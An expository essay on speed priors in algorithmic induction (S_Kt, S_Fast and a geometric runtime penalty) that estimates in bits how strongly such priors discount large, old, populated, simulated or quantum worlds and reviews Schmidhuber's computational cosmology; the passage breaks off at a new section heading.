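# What an agent wrongly believes when its prior penalises slow-to-compute worlds

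## How a prior can charge a world for its running time

An ideal learning agent is an imaginary reasoner that begins with no knowledge of its surroundings, receives a stream of data and predicts what comes next. It needs a prior, which is a probability for every hypothesis before any data arrive. A speed prior gives a hypothesis less probability the longer a computer needs to work out its predictions. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2000 and presented it at a learning theory conference as a new measure of simplicity in *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002). An agent with a speed prior begins by doubting every world that takes a lot of computing. This can include worlds that are very large or very old, hold many minds, run simulations or obey quantum physics. If the actual world is like that, the agent starts out with a mistaken view of it, and how mistaken depends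 on the exact form of the penalty for running time.

### Worlds as programs

The agent's observations form a string x of 0s and 1s. A hypothesis about what produces the string is a program p that outputs it, and "world" here means such a program. The length of the program in bits is |p|. The program runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer. The version used here reads its program in one direction only and never changes a bit it has printed. A world can include chance events, whose outcomes are then part of the program, so a thousand fair coin flips add about a thousand bits to its length.

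Now let a fair coin write the program. A given program of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so each additional bit halves its chances. The universal prior M, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is the probability that a machine running on such random bits prints something that starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum covers every program p that prints x, where a program ends at the last bit the machine has to read to print x. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) compares this formula with two old maxims: prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations, and keep every hypothesis that fits. M is consistent with both, since the shortest programs have the most weight and every program that fits has positive weight.

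One can also derive M without coin flips. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that a weighted average over a very broad class of hypotheses yields the same family of priors. This form makes the updating rule easy to see. When a new bit arrives, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that bit, then rescales the weights. For a program that prints one definite string, the multiplier is 1 or 0, so updating eliminates any such program that printed the wrong bit.

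Suppose the data have struck out all but two programs, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and that these two disagree about the next bit. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), a ratio of 4 to 1, so an agent with M gives 80% to the bit that the shorter program would print. (In the full theory infinitely many longer programs survive as well, with some on each side of the question.)

This calculation doesn't include running time. The 10-bit program would keep its 80% even if it needed a trillion years to print its next bit. In Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, a lecture for a general audience, Schmidhuber objects that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which he thinks conflicts with the ordinary notion of simplicity. He gives the example of files on a personal computer, most of which took microseconds to compute, while a few took hours and very few took days.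 The comparison supports a penalty for running time only if worlds come about somewhat as files do, on a machine with limited computing resources.

### Dividing by the running time

To charge for time one needs a common scale for time and length. Leonid Levin supplied one with the complexity measure Kt:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs p, of |p| + log2 t(p,x)

Here t(p,x) is the number of steps the machine takes to print x from p. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turned this sum into a prior by giving each program the weight 2^(−(|p| + log2 t)), which is the same as dividing its weight in M by its running time:

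S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p,x)

Doubling the running time t adds 1 to log2 t, which halves the program's weight, just as adding one bit to its length would. In the example of the two surviving programs, suppose the 10-bit program needs eight times as many steps as the other. Eight is three doublings, so the three-bit penalty outweighs its two-bit advantage in length. The odds go from 4 to 1 in its favour to 2 to 1 against it, and the probability of the next bit it predicts falls from 80% to 33%.

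The runtime discount of a world is the number of bits it loses in this way, log2 t. It grows slowly. A thousandfold increase in running time adds about 10 bits, and a millionfold increase adds about 20. A world that needs 10^30 steps loses about 100 bits, which is only about as much data as a dozen characters of plain text, but it divides the world's prior probability by 10^30.

Schmidhuber's own prior, S_Fast, has a slightly different form, because Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, built it from a procedure for running all programs at once. The procedure, FAST, works in phases. In phase i it executes 2^(i−|p|) instructions of every program of up to i bits, so that in phase 12 a 2-bit program gets 1,024 instructions and a 10-bit program gets 4. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, and Schmidhuber accordingly gives it half the probability:

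S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs that print x in phase i), for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on

He also gives an equivalent recipe with coins, which makes the formula easier to grasp. Toss a coin until it lands heads; if that took i tosses, allow 2^i steps. Then start the machine, and whenever it asks for another bit of program, toss the coin for that bit and cut the allowance in half. A program of |p| bits finishes only if the original allowance was at least 2^|p| times its running time, which has a probability of about 2^(−|p|)/t. The coin must also have produced the right |p| bits, which has probability 2^(−|p|). Multiplying the two gives

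S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p,x)

and Filan and colleagues prove that this is correct up to a constant factor. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) offers a similar picture, in which a monkey at a keyboard has to spell out a maximum running time before it types the program, and gets an empty output if the program overruns. Length counts twice in S_Fast, so it favours short, slow worlds more than S_Kt does. Both priors divide by t.

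They also share the property that Schmidhuber took as his starting point: all the data that no program can print within time t have a combined probability of at most order 1/t. Filan and colleagues prove this for S_Kt in one line. Among the strings that no program prints within t steps, they count only those whose shorter beginnings can all be printed in time, so that nothing is counted twice. Any program for such a string runs for more than t steps, so its weight is below 2^(−|p|)/t. The sum of these weights is therefore at most 1/t times the probability that coin flips produce one of these programs, which cannot exceed 1. So before it has seen anything, the agent gives a combined probability of at most one in a trillion to all data that need more than a trillion steps.

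### A charge for every step

A much harsher rule comes from a design for a safe AI system. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that works in a sealed room and seeks reward only within the current episode, a stretch of interaction of fixed length. Its hypotheses are pairs: a Turing machine, and a number ℓ of computation steps that the machine may use per episode. The prior weight of a pair contains one factor that shrinks as the machine gets more complicated, and a second factor, β^ℓ, where β is a constant between 0 and 1. The first factor does roughly the work of 2^(−|p|). The second is the geometric penalty, under which every allowed step multiplies the weight by β. (Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* records that the version published in 2020 replaced this prior with a quite different one.)

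A 1/t rule halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles, while a geometric penalty multiplies the weight by a constant β for every step. To compare them, take two programs that fit the same data, one of which is 20 bits shorter but takes a million times as many steps. The geometric penalty depends on the actual step counts, not just their ratio, so suppose the fast program needs 1,000 steps and the slow one a billion, all within one episode. Let β be 0.999999, so that each step reduces the weight by about a millionth.

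| Prior | Bits gained by the shorter program | Bits it loses for its running time | Odds, short and slow against long and fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 20 | 0 | about 1.05 million to 1 |
| S_Kt | 20 | 19.9 | 1.05 to 1 |
| S_Fast | 40 | 19.9 | about 1.1 million to 1 |
| Geometric penalty | 20 | about 1,443 | 1 to 2^1423 |

Under S_Kt the two programs get almost equal weight, since a million is very nearly 2^20. Under the geometric penalty the slow program gets almost no weight, even though β looks mild. β would have to be within about 14 billionths of 1 for the two to get equal weight. If both programs took ten times as long, the comparison under S_Kt would not change, but the runtime loss under the geometric penalty would grow tenfold, to more than 14,000 bits. Saying that a speed prior "slightly" or "utterly" disfavours some world therefore means little without specifying the rule. Most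 of what follows concerns the 1/t rule.

### What the clock measures

The quantity t(p,x) counts the steps program p takes until it has printed the last bit of x. Consider a program that prints 1,000 zeros in 1,000 steps and then searches for 10^30 steps before it prints bit 1,001. While the agent has seen only the 1,000 zeros, the program's discount is about 10 bits, and the coming search does not add to it. But to predict the next bit, the agent compares the two possible 1,001-bit strings, dividing the probability of each by that of the string it already has. For these longer strings, t(p,x) includes the search, so the program loses a further 90 bits. An agent with S_Kt therefore expects the next bit to come from some program that can print it quickly. Computation that a program does before it prints x also counts, whether or not it leaves any trace in x.

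Since printing a bit takes at least one step, t rises as the data accumulate, and under S_Kt the weight of every program, including the true one, falls towards zero over an endless history. The weights of the true program's rivals fall too, so its weight relative to theirs need not fall. Under the geometric penalty, ℓ is an allowance per episode and stays the same however many episodes there are. The true world therefore keeps a fixed positive prior weight for the whole life of the agent, which is why Cohen and colleagues could describe theirs as the first speed prior with "a grain of truth" on infinite sequences.

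Prediction depends on the relative weights of the programs that still fit, and any factor they have in common cancels. If every program that fits the data needs at least 2^60 steps, the 60 bits that all of them lose make no difference to what the agent believes. With S_Kt the lead of p over a rival q, in bits, is

(|q| − |p|) + (log2 t(q,x) − log2 t(p,x))

A slow world loses probability only if a faster program prints the same observations, and it loses less the longer that program is. The world's running time alone is therefore a poor guide to the agent's mistakes. Predicting them requires finding the program that imitates the world's observations with the lowest combined penalty for length and running time.

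An ideal agent with a speed prior knows what a slow-to-compute world predicts but gives that world little weight. The low weight doesn't come from any inability to do the computation. S_Kt itself takes an enormous amount of computation. The algorithm that Filan and colleagues give for it takes doubly exponential time in the length of the data. To compute the prior probability of a string to within 1%, when that probability is one in a thousand, the algorithm goes through 200,000 phases of FAST, which takes more than 2^200,000 steps. For S_Fast, the same precision at the same prior probability takes 17 phases and about four million steps. Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If S_Kt were, one could quickly generate a string by choosing, at every point, the bit to which S_Kt assigns the lower probability. The agent would mispredict every bit of that string, which contradicts the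 proof that it makes few errors on quickly computable strings.

Data can raise the weight of a slow program that starts with a low prior. If a machine has a hard time limit, though, it gets no prediction from a program that overruns the limit, so more data cannot help. Cohen is describing a low prior weight when he remarks, in the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, that his agent "will require evidence to entertain slow world-models". His construction contains both effects but keeps them separate. The same Turing machine appears in the prior many times, once for each allowance ℓ. Copies with too small an allowance eventually halt partway through the history and drop out. A copy with a large enough allowance keeps running and predicts correctly, but the factor β^ℓ reduces its prior weight from the start.

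### Distortion

A distortion here is a belief that differs, because of the runtime term alone, from the one M would give or the one a well-informed observer would hold. In the example of the two programs, the fall from 80% to 33% is a distortion relative to M, since dividing by t was the only change. An agent with only three bits of data will often guess wrong, but running time doesn't cause those mistakes, since M would do no better with so little data.

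In the table, the odds for S_Fast almost match those for M because the runtime term removed 20 bits and the doubled length penalty happened to put 20 back. The proper comparison for S_Fast is therefore a prior that counts length twice and ignores running time. Both priors must also use the same reference machine. Sterkenburg points out that, for any given string, the probabilities from two versions of M on different universal machines can stand in any ratio. Running times also depend on the machine. If one machine imitates another by squaring the number of steps, a 20-bit runtime penalty becomes a 40-bit one.

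M depends on a choice of machine, so a belief can differ from M without being false. To judge whether it is false, we can compare it with the beliefs of a well-informed observer, whom Filan and colleagues represent as a predictor that knows the true probabilities of the data. Suppose the agent's world is the 10-bit program. The observer is then certain of the next bit, while M gives that bit a probability of 80% and S_Kt gives it 33%, so the runtime term makes the agent's prediction less accurate. If the world is the faster 12-bit program, the runtime term raises the probability of the correct bit from 20% to 67%.

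## How strongly each kind of world is discounted

Nobody knows precisely how many steps the program for each kind of world would take. But under a 1/t rule, the runtime discount is only the logarithm of that number, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 changes the discount by about 10 bits.

### The whole universe

The biggest world with a published operation count is the observable universe. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd estimates the maximum number of elementary logical operations its matter can have performed since the big bang. He uses Margolus and Levitin's theorem that a physical system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy can pass through at most 2E/πħ fully distinguishable states per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. He counts each change of state as one operation, adds up the energy of all the matter near enough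 for its light to have reached us, and multiplies the resulting maximum rate by an age of about 10 billion years to get about 10^120 operations. He uses a separate entropy argument to estimate the universe's memory at about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if the gravitational field can also store information.

A program that runs for 10^120 steps has a runtime discount of log2(10^120), or about 399 bits, which is as much data as fifty characters of plain text.

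The operation count is an upper limit on the computing that the universe's matter can have done, and a lower limit on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. S_Kt and S_Fast instead depend on how many steps an ordinary computer takes to print what the agent observes. Such a computer may need vastly more steps than the operation count to simulate a quantum universe in full detail, but it could perhaps print the observations with much less detail. So 399 bits is best taken as a benchmark for the discount on a universe as large as ours whose physics is easy to compute. The discount also depends on the reference machine. If the machine needed the square of that number of steps, the discount would be 797 bits.

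### Long histories

In a fixed collection of matter, the number of operations per second stays roughly constant, so the total grows in proportion to age, and each doubling of the age adds one bit to the penalty. A universe that began 10 billion years ago is therefore penalised about 21 bits more than one of the same extent that began 6,000 years ago.

Lloyd's own total grows faster than this, because light from more and more galaxies reaches us as the universe ages. It equals the square of the universe's age in Planck times (about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds each), so each doubling of the age adds two bits to the discount. The universe is about 10^60 Planck times old, or about 200 doublings, which at two bits each gives the 399 bits again. Most of those doublings happened in the first second, by the end of which the discount had reached about 287 bits. The billions of years since then have added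 little more than 110.

Schmidhuber applies the one-bit rule to the future and predicts that it will be short. The rule holds, for the past as well, if later states of the universe take no more work to compute than earlier ones. If the universe grows and each time step takes longer to compute than the last, doubling its duration adds a penalty of more than one bit, as in the calculation with the expanding horizon.

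### Worlds that started recently

If long histories incur a penalty in bits, one might expect the agent to believe that the world began yesterday, with the fossils already in the ground. A program for such a world starts from a description of yesterday's state and runs the laws of physics from there.

Starting the world recently reduces the penalty only a little, because the program still has to compute a world of the same size, though for less time. A start one day ago saves about 42 bits, and a start one second ago saves about 58. Even a program that did almost no computing could save no more than 399 bits. But a program that starts recently must contain its whole starting state, including the contents of every library and the starlight already on its way to us. The program with the long history needs only the laws, a simple beginning and the outcomes of any chance events.

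A figure from Charles Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* gives a sense of how many bits the state takes. Two cells from opposite ends of the same organism share at least something like a hundred million bits of information, because both carry the same genome with the same evolutionary accidents frozen into it. This is about 250,000 times the largest possible saving, but not all of those bits necessarily count against the recent start. If those accidents were truly random, the program with the long history must contain their outcomes too, and bits that both programs contain cancel. Accidents that left no trace add no penalty overall, because the agent adds up all the programs that differ only in those accidents. The recent start is at a disadvantage only for the part of the present state that a long history would have computed from something shorter.

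Bennett's concept of logical depth measures this part. Take all the programs that print an object x, weighted by the chance that coin flips would produce them, and find the share of the total weight that belongs to programs finishing within t steps. If that share is less than 2^(−b), then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence. Without a runtime penalty, the quick origins of a deep object are thus at least b bits less likely, taken together, than the slow ones. A 1/t rule gives some of this back. If most of the weight belongs to histories of about T steps, and the quickest program for x takes t0 steps, the quick origins can overtake the slow ones only if

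log2(T/t0) > b

For a universe of 10^120 steps, the left side is at most 399. A recently started world therefore gains when the agent's data allow a description of its starting state with fewer than 399 bits of unexplained coincidence. The limit drops to 42 bits if the world started yesterday and is as large as ours. Under S_Fast each of those bits counts twice, so both limits are halved.

Some objects are old without being deep. Bennett's example is an old rock. Its isotope ratios record how long ago it solidified, but a short calculation can produce the same ratios without simulating the rock's history. His later essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) adds the sun, whose turbulent gas soon wipes out details such as the positions of past sunspots. A closed system as a whole also becomes shallow if it runs for long enough. Its depth grows at first, but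 eventually the traces of its history become statistically insignificant, and a program can write down the final state directly. An agent with a speed prior in such a world would wrongly conclude that the world was young.

Living things and their products, by contrast, are deep. Bennett judged a beer-can pull-tab to be nearly as deep as the civilisation that made the beer, because it is so implausible except as a by-product of one. Even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a long evolution, so the agent does not have to see much of the world before a recent start is heavily discounted. A world that started recently from a simple state is also unlikely to contain fossils already, because under what Bennett calls the slow growth law, a fast process has only a low probability of turning shallow objects into deep ones.

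The recent start does worst in a world whose accidents are only pseudorandom. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the earth's history with the output of a deterministic generator. The resulting plants and animals would be about as deep as ours, but a short program could now produce them and all the accidents in their history. A program that started yesterday would have to list the accidents that the long history generates, so the hundred million bits would no longer cancel.

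None of this proves that our world is deep enough. General lower bounds on depth are hard to prove because complexity theory has not settled whether everything computable with little memory is also computable in little time. The case against a recent start rests on the judgement that fifty characters of text seem far too few to explain the many ways in which tree rings, starlight, genomes and rock layers are consistent with one another about the past.

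### Other minds

To estimate how much a mind adds to a world's penalty, we need to know roughly how much computing a brain does. In *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He relies most on counting signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Assuming each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, he estimates that the brain performs 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough to do everything a brain can do, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. His 10^15 figure is still used, for example in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*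 (2026).

Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a lifetime at this rate takes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Counting each operation as one step, a program that computes one human life and nothing else has a discount of about 81 bits. The low end of Carlsmith's main range gives 74 bits and the high end 88. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls the requirements "radically uncertain" and cites an older range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. Even at the top of that range, the discount is only 131 bits.

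Carlsmith's figure is for the computation needed to match what a brain can do, not to copy its inner workings. That is the right quantity for a speed prior as long as the agent only sees how people behave. If the agent also looks at their neurons through a microscope, the program has to simulate the neurons too, and the higher figures become relevant.

Computing eight billion such lives, again with no universe around them, takes eight billion times as many steps as computing one. This adds 33 bits to the discount, for a total of 114. The second life adds one bit, and the eight-billionth adds less than a billionth of a bit.

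Now put one more human life into a universe that already takes 10^120 steps. The additional discount is less than 10^(−95) of a bit, and for eight billion lives it is still less than 10^(−85). In general, adding B steps to a program that already runs for A steps costs

log2(1 + B/A)

bits. When B is much smaller than A this is practically zero, however large B may be on its own. A 1/t rule charges the total, so it penalises the first large computation heavily and the next one hardly at all. The early universe provides another example. Lloyd estimates that inflation, a brief burst of exponential expansion that many cosmologists place at the start, involved about 10^20 operations within the horizon, give or take twelve powers of ten. A world consisting of that alone would have a discount of about 66 bits, but as a prelude to 10^120 further operations it adds nothing measurable.

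An agent with this kind of prior is therefore sceptical of worlds that are slow to compute, rather than of other people in particular. Once it has inferred from the data that it lives in such a world, the runtime term gives it almost no further reason to doubt that the world has many inhabitants, though a program may still leave out minds whose computation the agent never observes. The number of people makes a noticeable difference only in a world that is otherwise quick to compute, where the minds take up most of the runtime. Even there, going from one person to eight billion adds only 33 bits to the penalty.

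Bennett describes a similar pattern in biology. One bacterium in a flask of nutrient is much more complex than none, but only slightly less complex than the flaskful of descendants it soon produces, because the descendants are near copies. The 1/t rule gives the same pattern even if all the minds are different.

The discount depends on the total computation, not just the length of the history, because the reference machine does one thing at a time. As Aaronson points out in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, one processor can do in time 10^20 T whatever 10^20 processors can do in time T. The answer would change if the reference machine could run many processes side by side. Bennett makes this point when asked whether the pull-tab is as complex as the civilisation behind it. He says a parallel machine could simulate the rest of that civilisation without taking any longer. On such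 a machine, simulating eight billion lives would take no longer than simulating one, so the 33 bits would disappear.

### Simulations

Suppose the world the agent observes runs on a computer inside another world. If the outer world takes s steps for every step the inner world would take if run directly, the simulated version gets an extra penalty of log2 s bits. An overhead factor of 1,000 adds about 10 bits, and a second level of simulation with the same overhead adds about another 10.

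This assumes that s stays the same however long the simulated history gets. Schmidhuber gives a condition under which it does. He considers an observer inside one of the universes computed by FAST, his procedure for running all programs. The observer builds a machine that also runs FAST, which computes further observers, and so on. These nested simulations need not slow down exponentially. If computing the first n time steps of the observer's universe takes a number of steps proportional to n, the outer machine does a constant amount of work for each tick of the observer's clock, and the observer's machine runs at a fixed fraction of the outer machine's speed. Its simulations are then slower only by a constant factor, which adds a fixed number of bits to the discount at each level. If each level squared the running time instead, the discount would double with each level, from 399 bits to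 797 and then to 1,595.

The overhead has to include everything else the outer world does. Suppose a universe runs for 10^120 operations, and somebody in it eventually simulates eight billion human lives using 2 × 10^34 of them. Then s is about 5 × 10^85, and the simulated lives receive a penalty 285 bits larger than the same lives computed directly. Their penalty is almost the same as that of unsimulated lives in a universe of the same size, because both programs run for about 10^120 steps.

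The second comparison applies to the best-known simulation argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very likely die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations hardly ever simulate their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. In this argument, the alternative to being simulated is to be among the original people in a universe that could also hold the simulations, and a 1/t rule barely favours either possibility over the other.

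The prior does favour simulations that leave things out. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) estimates that simulating every atom in the observable universe in real time may take more than 10^80 operations per second, while simulating one human mind takes 10^15 to 10^20. Running the full simulation for the age of the universe would incur a penalty of at least 324 bits, compared with 81 to 98 bits for simulating one mind for eighty years.

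### Quantum worlds and faster substitutes

The discount could be far larger for worlds that obey quantum physics. As Aaronson explains, the state of a quantum computer with n quantum bits (qubits) consists of 2^n complex numbers called amplitudes. The direct way to simulate it on an ordinary machine is to store all the amplitudes and update them at every step. This takes time of order 2^n per step, so the discount is about n bits plus the logarithm of the number of steps. For a single quantum computer with 400 qubits, the discount is larger than the one given above for the whole universe.

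The universe itself is discounted far more if the machine is an ordinary computer than if it is a quantum one. A quantum computer can simulate any system with local interactions in a number of operations proportional to the time simulated, so Lloyd's count can serve as an estimate of the operations it would need. An ordinary machine that tracked every amplitude of a system with 10^90 qubits would need about 2^(10^90) steps, which would make the discount about 10^90 bits instead of 399.

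But this is the discount of one particular program. When the agent works out the probability of its observations, it adds up the weights of all the programs that print them, and some may be much faster. Let p be the direct simulation and q any other program that prints the same observations x. The probability of x under S_Kt is at least the weight of q. Compared with 2^(−|p|), which p would contribute if running time were free, the observations therefore lose at most

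log2 t(q,x) + |q| − |p|

bits. The smallest value of this expression over all such programs q is a cap on how much the slow running of p can reduce the probability of what the agent sees.

There is always a program that contains the observations x word for word and prints them. Its length is about |x|, and it finishes in about |x| steps. An agent with a million bits of data therefore never loses more than about a million bits of probability on them, even if the world that produced them has a nominal discount of 10^90.

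Often a much better substitute is available. Suppose the agent watches a quantum computer split a large number into its two prime factors, which Shor's algorithm does efficiently. A program can produce these observations without simulating the quantum computer if it contains the two primes from the start, multiplies them to get the large number, and displays the primes when the answer is due. The primes together take about as many bits as the number, so the program is hardly any longer, and the multiplication is very quick. Experiments with real quantum computers bear on how far such shortcuts extend.

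Filan and colleagues prove that fast programs dominate in the long run. If a program q prints the first n bits of a sequence in f(n) steps, and g(n) grows faster than f(n), then the share of S_Kt that comes from programs slower than g(n) shrinks to zero as n increases, though n may have to be very large. Their proof bounds the weight of the slow programs, relative to that of the fast ones, by 2^|q| × f(n)/g(n). For a fast program of 1,000 bits, this bound does not show that the fast programs dominate until the slow ones are slower by a factor of more than 2^1000.

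The cap applies to the agent's predictions, but not to its beliefs about what exists. If q prints the same observations as the direct simulation and will keep doing so, an agent that trusts q predicts perfectly well, but it still believes the world contains two prime numbers and a display instead of a quantum computer.

### When every step costs the same

Under a geometric penalty, the discount grows in proportion to the running time itself. With β at 0.999999, as in the earlier example, each step adds log2(1/β), or about 1.44 millionths of a bit, to the discount. This assumes that all the steps fall within a single episode, which is reasonable if the program must compute the world's past before it can print the agent's first observation.

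| World | Steps | Discount under 1/t, in bits | Discount under the geometric penalty, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human life, computed alone | 2.5 × 10^24 | 81 | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| Eight billion lives, computed alone | 2 × 10^34 | 114 | 2.9 × 10^28 |
| The same lives in a simulation with an overhead of 1,000 | 2 × 10^37 | 124 | 2.9 × 10^31 |
| A 300-qubit computer, simulated directly | 2 × 10^90 | 300 | 2.9 × 10^84 |
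| The observable universe, at one step per operation | 10^120 | 399 | 1.4 × 10^114 |
| One more human life in that universe | 2.5 × 10^24 more | less than 10^(−95) more | 3.6 × 10^18 more |
| The same matter for twice as long | 10^120 more | 1 more | 1.4 × 10^114 more |
| The universe as 10^90 qubits, simulated directly | about 2^(10^90) | about 10^90 | about 2^(10^90) |

Under the geometric penalty, a human life adds 3.6 × 10^18 bits to the discount, whether the program computes it alone or as part of a universe. Each additional person adds as much as the first, however much computation the rest of the world takes. A simulation overhead of 1,000 multiplies the discount by 1,000, whereas under the 1/t rule it adds about 10 bits.

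A milder β does not make the geometric penalty behave like the 1/t rule, because the geometric penalty has a built-in scale of about 1/(1 − β) steps and the 1/t rule has none. Computations much smaller than that scale are barely discounted, and the agent treats much larger ones as all but impossible until it has a correspondingly huge amount of data. For example, reducing the universe's discount to 399 bits would require a β only about 3 × 10^(−118) below 1. A single life would then be discounted by about 10^(−93) of a bit, and the agent would have practically no objection to any mind, or to any number of minds that could fit into the universe.

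The cap works as before, except that the running time of the substitute q now enters as t(q,x) × log2(1/β). Slow worlds are discounted so heavily that an agent with this prior will nearly always trust some faster program, even one millions of bits longer.

The discount also depends on what β applies to. In the version of their design published in 2020, Cohen and colleagues penalise memory instead of running time. Here ℓ counts the cells of a special tape, the only working memory that a program can move through during an episode. Between episodes the program has an unlimited, unpenalised tape. A world that takes 10^120 steps but fits into few cells is therefore hardly discounted. A universe with 10^90 bits of memory is also hardly discounted if the program can put off updating it until the episode is over. If the program has to keep all of it running during the episode, the discount at the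 same β is about 1.4 × 10^84 bits.

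## The view that the discounted worlds really are unlikely

Whether these discounts are errors depends on how universes come about. Suppose that whatever produced ours produces slow-to-compute universes exactly as rarely as S_Fast implies. An agent that uses S_Fast then gives such universes the right probability, and an agent that uses M, which ignores running time, gives them too much. Schmidhuber believes that universes come about in roughly this way. He therefore treats the consequences of his prior as predictions about physics, which he has been publishing since 2000.

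### Running every universe at once

The earliest version of this idea ignored computing time. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) imagines a "Great Programmer" who writes a program that runs all computable universes on one big computer. A computable universe is a sequence of states, each describable in finitely many bits, that some program prints in order. Running all of them takes much less information than running a particular one, because a very short program can go through every possible program in turn, whereas a program for just one universe usually has to list all the accidents of its history. So if simpler explanations are better, the hypothesis that all computable universes exist explains ours better than the hypothesis that ours exists alone.

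Since some programs never stop, the Great Programmer needs a schedule. The simplest one gives the first program every second step, the second program every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Each program gets a fixed share of the steps, so each universe appears as fast as its quickest program can produce it, apart from a constant factor that can be enormous. If the programs are listed from shortest to longest, a 10-bit program comes after more than 1,000 shorter ones and gets less than one step in 2^1000.

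FAST, the phased procedure behind S_Fast, divides the time more sensibly and gives a 10-bit program about one step in 1,000. Schmidhuber took its way of sharing time from a search method of Levin's and dropped the test for a solution. Running all the universes together delays each by at most a constant factor, and no other schedule can improve on FAST by more than a constant factor. The whole procedure fits into ten lines of code, which Schmidhuber showed in a 2012 talk, transcribed as *In the beginning was the code* (Schmidhuber, 2013).

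### Why long computations should be rare

In 1997 Schmidhuber assumed that the programmer of our universe "does not worry about computation time". He therefore used the universal prior and concluded from it only that the program for our universe is probably short. In 2000 he changed his assumption about computation time.

Schmidhuber's reason starts from the random bits in the definition of M. Drawing a universe from M requires random bits for the program, and these have no compact explanation, so a theory of everything that relies on them leaves its own starting point unexplained. Running all the programs avoids this problem because nobody has to pick one. But an actual computation then produces the universes, and he argues that one must accept its time limits. Some of the data that the more permissive priors allow take longer to compute than any computable bound. One could exclude only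 these data, or keep only what a machine can compute in polynomial time, but he considers both cut-offs arbitrary. He says that if he were a Great Programmer with large resources, still subject to the limits of computability, he would choose the fastest method, which is FAST. In the 2012 talk he makes the stronger claim that any Great Programmer with some self-respect would use it.

If an observer exists in one of these universes, the computer has reached at least the phase in which her history first appears. She doesn't know how many more phases it will run, or whether the Great Programmer takes any interest in her, since her universe may be an accidental by-product of a search for something else. Schmidhuber thinks a programmer is less likely to put resources into a search the more computation it requires, so the observer should regard late phases as improbable. If each phase takes twice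 as much computation as the one before and is half as probable, her prior is S_Fast.

The agent's world must have had enough computing power to produce what she has already observed, however much that took. Her prior affects only her beliefs about what she hasn't observed, including the future and parts of the past and present. If the argument is right, she should expect her world to contain little computation beyond what her observations require, and it is no more a mistake to expect this than to doubt that an opponent at cards holds four aces.

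The argument does not imply that other people are missing. In the 2012 talk Schmidhuber argues that a program for a universe like ours but without you would probably be longer and slower than the program that includes you. The sizes of the discounts under a 1/t rule support him. Leaving one human life out of a universe of 10^120 steps reduces the penalty by less than 10^(−95) of a bit, while the instructions to single out one person among eight billion take about 33 bits, each of which counts twice under S_Fast.

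### How long the universe will last

The forecast about duration follows from the halving of the phases. Suppose a program p first prints the history of the universe so far in phase k. It prints that history again in every later phase, so it contributes to the prior probability of the history

2^(−|p|) × (2^(−k) + 2^(−k−1) + 2^(−k−2) + …) = 2^(−|p|) × 2^(1−k)

For the universe to last 2^n times as long, p needs 2^n times as many steps, provided that each moment of history takes equally long to compute. The number of steps p may take doubles with each phase, so p first prints the longer history in phase k+n and contributes 2^(−|p|) × 2^(1−k−n). Dividing the second contribution by the first gives the probability that a history which has got this far will last 2^n times as long:

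2^(−n)

Other programs that print the same history may stop earlier, which is one reason Schmidhuber calls 2^(−n) an upper limit. Our universe is about 13.8 billion years old. By this reasoning, it has at most a 1 in 2 chance of reaching 27.6 billion years and at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching 14 trillion, and it lasts forever with probability zero.

Under S_Fast, the probabilities of "the history so far, then a 0" and "the history so far, then a 1" add up to less than the probability of the history so far. The shortfall is the probability that the history ends there, with no further bit. An agent could rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. It would then have no opinion about the end of the world, though its beliefs about which bit comes next would still reflect running time. A forecast of how long the world will last therefore requires treating the shortfall as a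 real chance that the world ends, as one would if a Great Programmer might switch off the computer.

Schmidhuber says that the forecast depends on how the work of computing the universe is spread over its history. If the total work grows faster than the universe's age, the chance of doubling that age is below 50%. Lloyd's count of operations, for example, grows as the square of the age, so doubling the age would quadruple the work, and the chance would be about 25%. The upper limit of 2^(−n) still holds in this case. It fails if early states are much harder to compute than later ones and we still live in an early state. For example, if the computer has already done nine-tenths of the work for a universe twice as old as ours, a 1/t rule gives our universe about a 90% chance of reaching that age.

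Without evidence to the contrary, Schmidhuber guesses that our universe is among the fastest ones, whose programs print output at a steady rate. One example is a universe whose state always has the same size, and which simple processors update by looking only at their neighbours. He admits that some expanding universes need descriptions that grow with time and take longer and longer to compute. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) repeats the limit of 2^(−n) without these qualifications.

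### Apparent randomness

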